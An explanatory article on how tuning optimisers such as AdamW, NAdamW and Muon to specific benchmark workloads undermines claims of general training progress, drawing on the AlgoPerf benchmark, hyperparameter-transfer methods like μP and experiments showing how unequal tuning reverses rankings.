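# Benchmark-specific tuning of optimisers and claims of general algorithmic progress

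## Training algorithms, workloads and the claim of general progress

Benchmark-specific tuning means fitting a training algorithm's settings to the tasks of the benchmark used to evaluate it. A training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs are good enough. An algorithm tuned this way can rank first on the benchmark but offer little benefit on other tasks. This matters to anyone choosing an algorithm for their own task, because training is expensive and most of the evidence for any new algorithm comes from a handful of standard tasks.

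### What an optimiser does in one step

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training changes. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a small batch of examples. At each step the program computes the gradient of the loss: for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The optimiser is the rule that turns this gradient into an update. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

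$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Training repeats the step many thousands of times.

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts. Training is slow if it is too small, and the loss can diverge if it is too large. Most practitioners also vary it on a schedule, raising it during a warm-up phase and then lowering it to nearly zero, which makes the planned length of the run a setting too. Other hyperparameters include the strength of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero and helps reduce overfitting, and the rate at which the optimiser discounts old gradients.

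Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, describe most training algorithms as templates, because users must choose the hyperparameters, or a procedure for finding them, before running the algorithm. Such a procedure needs a search space (the values it may try) and a tuning budget (the number of runs allowed). Five hyperparameters with four candidate values each make 1,024 combinations. Hardly anyone has the compute to try them all, so the result depends on which ones they try. Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure is part of the algorithm, and that the same update rule with two different tuning procedures should count as two methods.

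### From momentum to Muon

SGD with momentum updates the parameters using a decaying sum of the current and past gradients, $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t$, so that consistent gradients accumulate and random fluctuations cancel out. The heavy-ball version computes the gradient at the current parameters, while Nesterov's version computes it near the point where momentum is about to take them.

Adam gives each parameter its own step size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

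$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the gradient's scale. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 100 and another's is steadily 0.01, Adam with the default $\alpha = 0.001$ moves both by about 0.001 per step. Plain SGD with the same learning rate would move the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.00001.

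Adam is also an example of a template. Kingma and Ba wrote that its hyperparameters "typically require little tuning", and they recommended default values they considered good for the problems they had tested. In their own experiments, though, they searched a dense grid of hyperparameters and reported results from the best setting.

AdamW corrects how software libraries combined Adam with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The libraries added this pull to the gradient, so Adam's division by a running measure of gradient size weakened it for weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, apply the pull as a separate step, at the same rate for every weight. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum.

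All of these treat parameters one at a time. *Shampoo* (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) instead treats a layer's weights as a matrix or higher-dimensional array, and keeps one rescaling matrix for each dimension. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs two matrices of a million entries each, whereas a single matrix relating every weight to every other would need a trillion. Muon also works on whole matrices. It takes a layer's momentum matrix and sets all its singular values (its strengths along independent directions) to roughly one, so that no direction dominates the update. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical post on speeding up that calculation, Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, but each step takes more computation.

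Three further methods recur in recent comparisons:

- Schedule-Free AdamW drops the learning-rate schedule and uses a running average of the parameters as the finished model, so nobody has to fix the length of training in advance. It still has settings to tune. Oikonomou (2025), in *Taking the Road Less Scheduled with Adaptive Polyak Steps*, notes that the SGD form needs a tuned base learning rate, and the AdamW form proved sensitive to its $\beta$ values in the experiments of *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025).
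- AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW's fast one. The default decay rates in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) are 0.9 and 0.9999, which correspond to memories of about 10 and 10,000 steps.
- DiLoCo has two loops. Each worker machine takes many AdamW steps alone, and an outer step with Nesterov momentum then merges the results. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for poorly connected machines; with eight workers it matched fully synchronous training on a standard text dataset with 500 times less communication.

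### A narrow claim and a general one

Suppose a new optimiser trains ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to a set accuracy in 20% less time than AdamW. Repeated runs on the same hardware against a well-tuned AdamW can settle whether this configuration trains ResNet-50 faster. The claim that the algorithm trains models faster in general is a prediction about models that nobody has yet trained with it. The ResNet-50 result is weak evidence for that claim, especially if the inventors chose the settings using results on ResNet-50.

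Readers often cannot tell whether a paper claims a general improvement or an improvement on one workload. Dahl and colleagues use "workload" to mean a training task defined by its dataset, model, loss function and target score. They observe that papers on new models tend to state a precise score on a named dataset, while papers on optimisers favour phrases like "works well in practice". They also call it very tempting to present a method as a general improvement when it helps on one specific workload.

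A general claim can be true even when the original evidence for it is narrow. Loshchilov and Hutter hoped that AdamW would spare practitioners from choosing a different optimiser for each dataset, and they tested it on image recognition. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) note in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* that Adam and its variants became the main optimisers across deep learning. It took years of use on other tasks to establish that they worked so widely, which the original experiments could not have shown.

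Specialised methods are worth developing. A company that retrains the same recommendation model every night gains from any setting that shortens the run, even if that setting would not suit a speech recogniser. Dahl and colleagues call the search for the best algorithm on a single workload legitimate, and expect practitioners to prefer a specialised algorithm that is four times faster on their problem, however few other problems it suits. They put general methods first because model designs still change quickly, and a method fitted to one design may not be useful once that design is replaced. It is wrong, however, to present a specialised gain as progress in training neural networks in general.

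A claim of general progress cannot cover every conceivable task. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered search algorithms that look for the lowest value of a function on a finite set of points and never test the same point twice. They proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible functions, weighted equally. Better optimisers for neural networks are still possible, because almost all the functions in that average are patternless, so the value at one point gives no information about the values at neighbouring points. The losses of real neural networks have structure, which is why following a gradient works at all. But an algorithm can only be better relative to some distribution of tasks, so anyone who claims general progress should say which distribution they mean.

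For most published optimisers, claims of generality implicitly cover the tasks people usually test on, which are not a neutral sample. Dahl and colleagues point out that popular benchmark tasks tend to be unusually stable to train, and that many evolved alongside the optimisers their creators used. For example, Adam should do well on architectures that people designed while training with Adam. The meaning of "general" also depends on how much tuning the claim allows. Kasimbeg and colleagues argue that the main burden is tuning that users must repeat for each workload. If someone could tune an algorithm once on a small digit-recognition task and reuse the settings for a large translation model, the number of hyperparameters would not matter.

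### AlgoPerf

The most thorough attempt to test the general claim is AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms that Dahl and colleagues designed within the consortium MLCommons. They designed it because researchers could not tell which training method was best. A 2021 survey had listed well over a hundred methods, almost all of them said by their inventors to bring significant benefits, and the people who propose a method usually also choose and tune the baselines it has to beat. AlgoPerf instead compares methods in a common contest and fixes the hardware so that only the algorithm can make the difference. MLCommons's older benchmark, MLPerf Training, mostly compares hardware and systems. MLCommons opened the first AlgoPerf competition in November 2023 with a prize pool of $50,000.

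The measure is time-to-result, the time an algorithm needs to reach a fixed target score on fixed hardware. A fixed target is necessary because the training curves of two algorithms often cross. Dahl and colleagues show two Adam runs on ResNet-50 that swap the lead several times before ending at 24.0% and 24.4% error, so which run looks faster depends on when they are compared. To set each target, they gave four standard optimisers 200 tuning runs apiece, repeated the best configuration with 20 random seeds and took the median of the best validation scores. They count elapsed time instead of steps because an entry may redefine what a step is, and a Muon step takes more computation than an AdamW step.

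The first competition used eight workloads on a machine with eight Nvidia V100 processors. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1, which adds a language model as the ninth workload and runs on four newer A100s.

| Task | Dataset | Model | Target in version 1 | Base time limit (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Criteo 1TB | DLRM small | cross-entropy 0.124 | 2.5 |
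| MRI reconstruction | fastMRI | U-Net | structural similarity 0.724 | 0.8 |
| Image classification | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22.6% errors | 13.9 |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Vision Transformer | 22.7% errors | 17.9 |
| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | Conformer | 8.6% word errors | 12.1 |
| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% word errors | 10.3 |
| Molecular properties | OGBG | graph neural network | average precision 0.281 | 3.1 |
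| Translation | WMT | Transformer | BLEU 30.8 | 4.5 |
| Language modelling (new) | FineWeb-Edu 10B | decoder-only Transformer | perplexity 22.3 | 8.9 |

AlgoPerf's workloads represent a distribution of moderate-sized supervised and language-modelling tasks that resemble those in current use. Dahl and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, which might need different methods, so a win on AlgoPerf is not direct evidence that an algorithm would train reinforcement-learning systems well.

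In the first competition, an entry could define only four functions, which set up the optimiser's internal state, updated the parameters, selected the training data and chose a batch size (the number of examples per step). Version 1 adds a fifth that prepares the model for evaluation, which methods that average their parameters need. The batch size may differ between workloads because algorithms differ in how much memory they use. Entrants may not alter the model, invent new data augmentation or write faster low-level code. The rules also bar entries that detect a particular workload and load settings prepared for it. The competition also uses modified workloads, drawn after entries close, to penalise brittle entries.

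There are two tuning rulesets, each with its own ranking. Under external tuning, an entrant submits one search space for all workloads, and the organisers try a few settings from it on each workload and count only the fastest. The 2023 design allowed 20 tries. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition allowed five, and that the organisers repeated the process five times and took the median. This ruleset simulates tuning by a team that can do a handful of runs in parallel. Under self-tuning, the entry gets a single run per workload, and any time it spends adjusting itself counts as training time. To compensate, the time limit for self-tuning entries was three times the normal limit in the first competition and is 1.5 times the normal limit in version 1.

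A win under external tuning supports the claim that an algorithm is fast across these workloads for someone prepared to try five settings on each. Self-tuning is a harder test because the same starting configuration has to work for tasks as different as click prediction and speech recognition. Entrants still know the base workloads in advance and can use as much compute as they like to search for that configuration on them. The configuration they find may therefore be fitted to the benchmark as a whole, though one that works on nine such different tasks is more likely to work on a tenth than one chosen for ResNet-50 alone.

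## Why settings tuned to one workload do not carry over

A learning rate that suits one network can be far too high or too low for another, so the ranking of two algorithms can depend on whether users may retune them for each task. This example uses invented numbers for each algorithm's speed-up over a common reference, where 2.0 means half the reference's training time and 0.5 means twice as long.

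| Constructed example | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, setting 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Algorithm A, setting 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Algorithm B, its only setting | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With per-workload tuning, A uses setting 1 on the first workload and setting 2 on the second, and averages 2.0 against B's 1.5. With one setting for both workloads, A averages 1.25 and B does better. Both results are correct. A is better for someone who can try both settings on every new task, and B for someone who gets a single attempt. Anyone who sees only A's result with setting 1 on workload 1, then uses that setting on workload 2, will wait three times as long as with B.

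### The cost of sharing one setting

Dahl and colleagues measured this cost for four optimisers on AlgoPerf's eight original workloads. For each optimiser they sampled a set $H$ of 100 hyperparameter settings and trained every workload once with every setting, for a fixed number of steps. Write $\mathrm{val}(w,h)$ for the validation result on workload $w$ with setting $h$, and $\mathrm{val}_H(w)$ for the best result that any of the 100 settings achieved on that workload. Their measure is

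$$\Phi(H) = \min_{h \in H}\; \max_{w}\; \left| \frac{\mathrm{val}(w,h) - \mathrm{val}_H(w)}{\mathrm{val}_H(w)} \right|$$

The fraction is the relative loss from using $h$ on workload $w$ instead of that workload's own best setting. The maximum over workloads is the largest such loss for $h$, and the minimum over settings is the smallest worst-case loss that any single setting achieves. If one setting were best on every workload, $\Phi(H)$ would be zero.

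| Optimiser | Φ(H) | Workload that suffers most | Result with its own best setting | Result with the shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.169 | Vision Transformer | 22.5% errors | 26.3% errors |
| AdamW | 0.195 | Conformer | 7.8% word errors | 9.4% word errors |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.230 | ResNet-50 | 22.7% errors | 27.9% errors |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.239 | ResNet-50 | 22.5% errors | 27.9% errors |

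Even for NAdamW, each of the 100 settings was at least 16.9% worse on some workload than the best setting for that workload. This gap is large in practice. On the Vision Transformer, NAdamW met AlgoPerf's target of a 22.7% error rate with the best setting for that network, but missed it by a wide margin with the setting shared across workloads.

Each figure rests on one training run per setting, and repeated runs on the speech workloads vary a lot. In the 20 repeats that Dahl and colleagues used to set the Conformer's target, the word error rate ranged from 7.6% to 10.4%, which is wider than the gap behind AdamW's 0.195, so that value may be partly due to chance. Chance does not explain the penalty itself, because the same AdamW setting was also 16% to 17% worse on DeepSpeech, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, and repeated runs of the two image classifiers differed by only about 1% and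 2%. Picking the best of 100 single runs also favours lucky ones, so $\Phi(H)$ probably overstates the penalty slightly.

$\Phi(H)$ compares the quality of models after a fixed number of steps. AlgoPerf ranks algorithms by time, and Kasimbeg and colleagues devised a matching measure for their 2026 results. They score setting $c$ on workload $w$ by dividing the workload's time limit by the time the run needs to reach the target:

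$$S_w(c) = \frac{T_w}{t_w(c)}$$

A score of 2 means that the run took half the time limit. A run that would need more than twice the limit scores zero. Retention is the score of the best shared setting divided by the score with per-workload tuning, both averaged over the $W$ workloads:

$$R = \frac{\max_c \frac{1}{W}\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)}$$

The numerator and denominator differ only in whether the setting is chosen before or after averaging. In the constructed example, A's retention is 1.25 divided by 2.0, or 62.5%, and B's is 100%.

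Kasimbeg and colleagues sampled 100 settings for each of four algorithms and ran each setting on all nine workloads of AlgoPerf's version 1:

| Algorithm | Score with per-workload tuning | Score with best shared setting | Retention | Settings averaging 0.20 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
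| DiLoCo (on a single worker) | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

The reversal in the constructed example also appears in real data. Muon scores 31% higher than NAdamW when each workload gets its own setting, and 6% lower when all nine share one. Muon is therefore worth considering for a practitioner with one important model and time to tune it, but the case for it as a default is much weaker. DiLoCo keeps a larger share of its score than Muon does under a shared setting, yet Muon is faster in both cases, so high retention alone does not make an optimiser better.

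The large differences in this table are more trustworthy than the small ones. Many runs did not reach the target within the time limit. For these, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted a power law to the run's progress and projected when it would reach the target, up to twice the limit. A 6% gap between NAdamW and Muon could easily depend on such projections. The score is also an arithmetic mean, so a single workload can change it a lot. Muon's entry on the 2026 leaderboard reached the molecular-properties target in about a sixth of the base time limit, which gives a score of about six on that workload and adds about 0.67 to the average over nine workloads.

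The figures also depend on the search spaces, which differ greatly in width. NAdamW's learning rate could vary by a factor of 500, AdEMAMix's by a factor of 10,000, and Muon's extra multiplier for matrix updates by a factor of a million. DiLoCo's inner learning rate varied by a factor of only about three. Its 1% failure rate is therefore largely due to earlier narrowing of the range, and someone who started from a wide range would see many more failures.

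The algorithms also had different numbers of hyperparameters, and 100 samples cover a space more thinly the more dimensions it has. Kasimbeg and colleagues call this a confounding factor that is unavoidable in practice. Their table of results lists three tuned hyperparameters for NAdamW and five for Muon, but their description of the search spaces lists seven and nine. Finally, they chose each shared setting based on its results on these same nine workloads. On a tenth workload, it would probably do worse relative to a setting tuned for that workload.

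### Which settings conflict

To find out which hyperparameters cause this problem, Kasimbeg and colleagues measured how much each hyperparameter's values in the best 10% of settings on each workload differed from those in the full sample. A hyperparameter needs little tuning if good runs occur across its whole range, and a lot if they cluster in a narrow band. The learning rate was consistently one of the two most important hyperparameters, and most of the algorithms were also sensitive to momentum.

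A narrow band of good learning rates is a problem because the band differs between workloads. For NAdamW, the learning rates of the top 5% of settings on the Conformer hardly overlap with those on DeepSpeech, although both networks transcribe the same recordings. For AdEMAMix, the good range for MRI reconstruction barely overlaps with those of three other workloads and does not overlap with those of two more. The top 5% of 100 settings is only five runs, so the edges of these ranges are approximate.

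In the search that Dahl and colleagues ran in 2023 to set AlgoPerf's targets, the best learning rate also depended on the workload. NAdamW's was 0.0013 on the Conformer and 0.0050 on DeepSpeech. Across the five workloads where NAdamW beat the other three optimisers, its best learning rate varied by a factor of six. Nesterov momentum came first on two workloads, with a learning rate of 0.029 for MRI reconstruction and 2.49 for molecular properties, 87 times higher.

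The best values of other hyperparameters also differed between workloads. NAdamW's $\beta_2$, which sets how many steps the optimiser effectively averages over when it estimates the size of past gradients, was 0.629 on DeepSpeech, or about three steps. On the other four workloads, the best values correspond to roughly 200 to 800 steps. The best weight decay was 0.004 for click prediction on Criteo and 0.16 for the Conformer. One likely reason is that a model trained on Criteo's 4.2 billion examples has little opportunity to overfit. Each value is the single best result from a random search, and neighbouring values might have done nearly as well, so the exact ratios matter less than the rough size of the differences.

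### Small changes that reverse a ranking

Click prediction and speech recognition differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to explain why the best settings change. Dahl and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which they kept the task fixed and altered one detail of the network.

The first used a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The stride is the number of pixels the network's filters move at a time as they slide across the image. A stride of two halves the image's height and width. Dahl and colleagues changed the stride in the last group of layers from two to one, so the image no longer shrank there and the final layer received 51,840 inputs instead of 640.

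The second experiment added batch normalisation after every residual connection in a 200-layer ResNet. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch, and a residual connection is a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. The third experiment compared two published versions of the Transformer for translation. They differ in where they apply layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs for each example separately. The original version, post-LN, applies it between the residual blocks, and the newer version, pre-LN, applies it inside them.

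| Network and measure | Training algorithm | Standard or pre-LN | Modified or post-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, stride change (errors) | Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| | AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| | Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |
| ResNet-200, extra batch normalisation (errors) | Nesterov | 20.90% | no learning rate worked |
| | AdamW | 26.26% | 27.22% |
| | Nesterov with gradient clipping | 20.91% | 20.94% |
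| Transformer, layer normalisation (BLEU, higher is better) | Nesterov | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| | AdamW | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| | NAdamW | 31.3 | 30.9 |
| | Shampoo | 30.2 | 29.9 |

On the standard Wide ResNet, Nesterov momentum beat AdamW, mostly because AdamW overfitted, reaching a lower loss on the training data but making more errors on the test data. On the modified network, AdamW won easily, even though Dahl and colleagues searched again for the best learning rate for each network. Nesterov needed a warmup. When its learning rate rose gradually over the first 1,000 steps, its error rate was 3.78%, again lower than AdamW's. A researcher who had tested only the modified network without warmup would have credited AdamW with an advantage that came from Nesterov's missing warmup.

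The ResNet experiment shows how hard such failures are to foresee. In a 50-layer version of the network, the extra normalisation layers slightly helped Nesterov momentum. In a 200-layer version, they stopped Nesterov momentum from training the network at every learning rate tried, and this time warmup was not enough to fix the problem. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set maximum, restored the original result.

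In the Transformer experiment, the ranking of the optimisers hardly changes between versions, but the difficulty of tuning them changes. Dahl and colleagues ran 100 random settings per optimiser on each version, then repeatedly sampled 20 of the results to estimate the best score a 20-run search would find. The expected best score fell from 31.0 to 29.7 BLEU for AdamW and from 28.9 to 20.0 for Nesterov. Nesterov's lower score had a standard deviation of 7, so translation quality could vary widely from one 20-run search to another.

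### Curvature at the start of training

Dahl and colleagues traced the first two failures to the curvature of the loss at the start of training, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The stride change raised the curvature from 32 to 1,052, and the extra batch normalisation raised it above ten billion.

A one-parameter example shows why curvature limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$, a valley with its lowest point at zero and curvature $\lambda$. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

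$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, the distance from the lowest point shrinks at every step. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further away than it started, and the loss grows without limit. The largest stable learning rate is therefore $2/\lambda$, which is about 0.06 for a curvature of 32 and about 0.002 for a curvature of 1,052. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature sets the limit. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

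The limit is still a good guide for real losses, even though they are not simple valleys. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, measured curvature while training image classifiers, language models and translation models using SGD with momentum. Training succeeded only when the parameters entered a region where the curvature was below roughly $2/\eta$. A network could start above that limit and still train well, because mild instability moves the parameters around until they reach a flatter region. The further above the limit it started, the more likely it was to diverge.

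The Wide ResNet fits this account. Dahl and colleagues show its training curves at a learning rate of 0.215, which puts the curvature limit at about 9. The standard network trained smoothly even though its curvature started at roughly three times the limit, while the modified network started at more than 100 times the limit. The modified network's loss became unstable and recovered within the first ten steps, but the run never caught up.

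Warmup works because it uses the mild kind of instability. As the learning rate rises, the limit $2/\eta$ falls until it meets the network's curvature. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), the loss then jumps briefly, the curvature drops, and training is stable until the limit meets the curvature again. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation. With a learning rate of 0.1 from the start, the network diverged within three steps. When they raised the learning rate to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, the curvature fell steadily and the network trained. An initialisation that starts the network in a flat region worked equally well without warmup.

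They also found that the order of operations inside a block can change the usable learning rate. The common form of ResNet-50 trained at learning rates as high as 10, but a published variant that applies normalisation and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it diverged above 0.5. A learning rate tuned for SGD on the first network could therefore be 20 times too high for the second, although both are 50-layer ResNets trained on the same images.

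The initial curvature is not enough to determine the right learning rate. Gilmer and colleagues saw both versions of the Transformer diverge even when they started below the limit, because the curvature rose sharply in the first few steps. The limit is also only an upper bound. The stable learning rate that gives the best model depends on other things too, such as training length and the amount of regularisation.

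AdamW suffered much less than Nesterov momentum in all three experiments. A probable reason is that a steep starting point produces huge gradients, which SGD with momentum turns into huge steps, while AdamW's division cancels their size. Dahl and colleagues likewise found it surprisingly difficult to design modified workloads that would need new NAdamW settings. Stronger data augmentation, noisy labels and rescaled residual connections often changed how well the model did but mostly left the best learning rate unchanged. There were exceptions, such as the Conformer, which did better at higher learning rates with a different activation function. For momentum methods, by contrast, trivial changes were enough to move the best learning rate.

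NAdamW's settings thus carry over well to many edited versions of a single network, but much less well to a different kind of task, as its $\Phi(H)$ of 0.169 and retention of 65.5% show.

### Hyperparameter transfer

Retuning requires the most compute for large models, where a single run may take weeks, and most research on avoiding retuning concerns model size. The best-known method is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) credits to Yang and Hu. It is a set of rules for changing the initial weights and the learning rates as a network gets wider, so that the best base learning rate stays roughly the same.

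In a hidden layer of width $n$, each output is a sum over $n$ inputs. If one training step moves every weight by $\eta$ and these changes all push the output in the same direction, the output changes by about $n\eta$. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 makes that change 16 times larger, so μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by 16 when the optimiser is AdamW. The embedding layer keeps its learning rate because it looks up one vector for each word or word fragment and does not sum over the width. A user can therefore find the best learning rate on a small model, which takes less compute to train, and calculate the large model's rate from it.

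The theory behind μP assumes that the number of training steps is small compared with the model's width, that weight updates line up fully with the signals they act on, and that the dataset does not grow with the model. None of this holds for real language models. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) investigated why μP works anyway. They identified four differences between μP and the standard parameterisation and trained language models with all 16 combinations. With AdamW, nearly all of μP's advantage came from the embedding layer. In their version of the standard parameterisation, this layer's learning rate shrinks as the model gets wider, until it is so low that training becomes unstable. Correcting that rate alone made the standard parameterisation transfer about as well as μP.

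They also showed that transfer can be good in one respect and poor in another. They judged it by how predictable the loss is at larger widths, whether an error in the transferred learning rate does more or less harm as the model grows, and how good the final loss is. Weight decay made the loss more predictable, but when training data grew in proportion to the model, weight decay also made errors in the learning rate more harmful.

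Small experiments and large runs differ in more than width. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) cites an earlier proof that in simple networks under μP, the critical learning rate is still proportional to $L^{-3/2}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. A network four times as deep would need one-eighth of the learning rate. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced CompleteP, a set of rules for Transformers that covers both depth and width. The rules also depend on the optimiser. For one variant of Muon, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a hidden-layer learning rate that is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. A model 16 times as wide therefore needs a quarter of the learning rate with this variant, but a sixteenth with AdamW.

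Batch size and training length need their own scaling rules. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that the best learning rate did not carry over without adjustment when either one changed. Their rule doubles both the learning rate and the weight decay for a batch four times as large. When they trained four times as long with the same batch size, the best learning rate roughly halved. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) adds, citing other recent research, that μP's benefit appears mainly early in training and lasts longer only if the user also adjusts weight decay.

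Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested how well fine-grained tuning transfers to larger training runs. On a model with 50 million parameters, they tuned the hyperparameters separately for 13 types of component. A model with one common value for each hyperparameter needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned one. When they transferred both configurations to runs with several hundred times as much compute, the advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.3, which is still a valuable saving. They do not know whether the transfer rules were imperfect or whether large models benefit less from separate tuning. They tested only Transformer language models, on one dataset and with one type of learning-rate schedule.

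These methods mostly do not help with carrying settings from one task to another. Each starts with a search on a small version of the model the user wants to train. With μP, a good learning rate for a small Conformer can help the user choose one for a large Conformer, but not for DeepSpeech. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026), in *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, write that under μP the tuning is "relocated rather than removed", because every new architecture needs a new search on a small model.

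Hou and colleagues designed their own method to remove the search. Transformers often multiply two weight matrices, $U$ and $V$, in sequence. Making $U$ ten times larger and $V$ ten times smaller leaves their product the same but makes the gradient for $V$ ten times larger. Because $V$ is also ten times smaller, a step of plain SGD changes it by 100 times as much relative to its size. The best learning rate therefore depends on a scale that has no effect on what the network computes. The method fixes the scale of both matrices after every step and stores the remainder in a third, diagonal matrix between them. The learning rate for each matrix then follows from its shape and a single constant.

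They chose that constant once, from five candidates, using small Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They then used it unchanged on larger image datasets, two other Transformer designs and language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On the CIFAR datasets, the method beat an ordinary model with tuned learning rate and weight decay by 1.6 and 1.3 percentage points on average. On the new tasks, it roughly matched ordinary models that Hou and colleagues had tuned separately for each task. The clear lead on CIFAR may be partly because the constant was chosen there. The more useful result is that the method roughly matched tuned models on both images and text without a new search.

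All the networks in these tests were Transformers, and the ImageNet results come from single runs. AlgoPerf could not test the method on other kinds of network, because its rules forbid changes to the model.

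## How unequal tuning produces a false winner

Good optimiser settings do not carry over from one workload to another, so anyone who compares two optimisers on a task has to tune both for it. If one is tuned better, it can win a comparison that it should have drawn or lost, even if both train the same network on the same data and hardware, with the same number of tuning runs.

### The search space

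Dahl and colleagues showed the effect by comparing AdamW with itself. They defined a broad search space and a narrow one inside it, both of which look reasonable in advance.

| Hyperparameter | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
| Weight decay | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| $\beta_1$ | 0.9 | 0 to 0.999 |

They trained AlgoPerf's eight original workloads with 100 settings from each space, then simulated 20-run searches by resampling the results, as in their Transformer experiment. The narrow space gave the better median result on every workload, though the difference was negligible for click prediction and MRI reconstruction. These are the medians for the other six:

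| Workload | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3% errors | 24.3% errors |
| Vision Transformer | 22.0% errors | 23.6% errors |
| Conformer | 7.6% word errors | 8.1% word errors |
| DeepSpeech | 11.3% word errors | 12.1% word errors |
| Molecular properties (higher is better) | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Translation (higher is better) | 31.4 BLEU | 31.0 BLEU |

AdamW meets AlgoPerf's version 1 targets on the Vision Transformer, DeepSpeech and molecular property workloads when tuned over the narrow search space, but misses all three when tuned over the broad one.

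The broad space does worse because most of its runs use poor settings. On the logarithmic scale used to sample both spaces, the narrow ranges cover about 39% of the broad learning-rate range and 25% of the broad weight-decay range. Only about one broad-space run in ten therefore falls within both narrow ranges, or two in a budget of 20. With enough runs, the broad space would do at least as well, since it contains every setting in the narrow one. At 20 runs, however, a new optimiser could beat the broadly tuned AdamW by a percentage point on ResNet-50 but only match the narrowly tuned one.

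### The tuning budget

The number of runs matters because the best of many random attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose a random setting gives an error rate anywhere between $a$ and $b$ with equal probability. The best of $n$ settings then has an expected error rate of

$$a + \frac{b-a}{n+1}$$

In this invented example, optimiser A is excellent when well tuned but easy to tune badly, while optimiser B is neither excellent nor bad at any setting.

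| Constructed example | A (22% to 32% errors) | B (23% to 25% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1 setting | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Best of 5 settings | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| Best of 20 settings | 22.5% | 23.1% |

B wins with fewer than seven tuning runs, and A wins with more than seven. A does 1.2 percentage points better with 20 runs than with five, so unequal tuning can produce a gap even when the same optimiser is on both sides of the comparison. An inventor who has spent months on a new method and an afternoon on the baseline is making a similarly unequal comparison.

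Sivaprasad and colleagues (2020) found such reversals on real tasks, according to Dahl and colleagues. They recommended that anyone proposing an optimiser publish a distribution from which users can draw settings for any workload. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared 15 popular training algorithms at four different budgets. They had to choose the search spaces themselves, based on the original papers, so an optimiser's inventor could still object that the ranges did not suit the method. Most of their tasks were also small.

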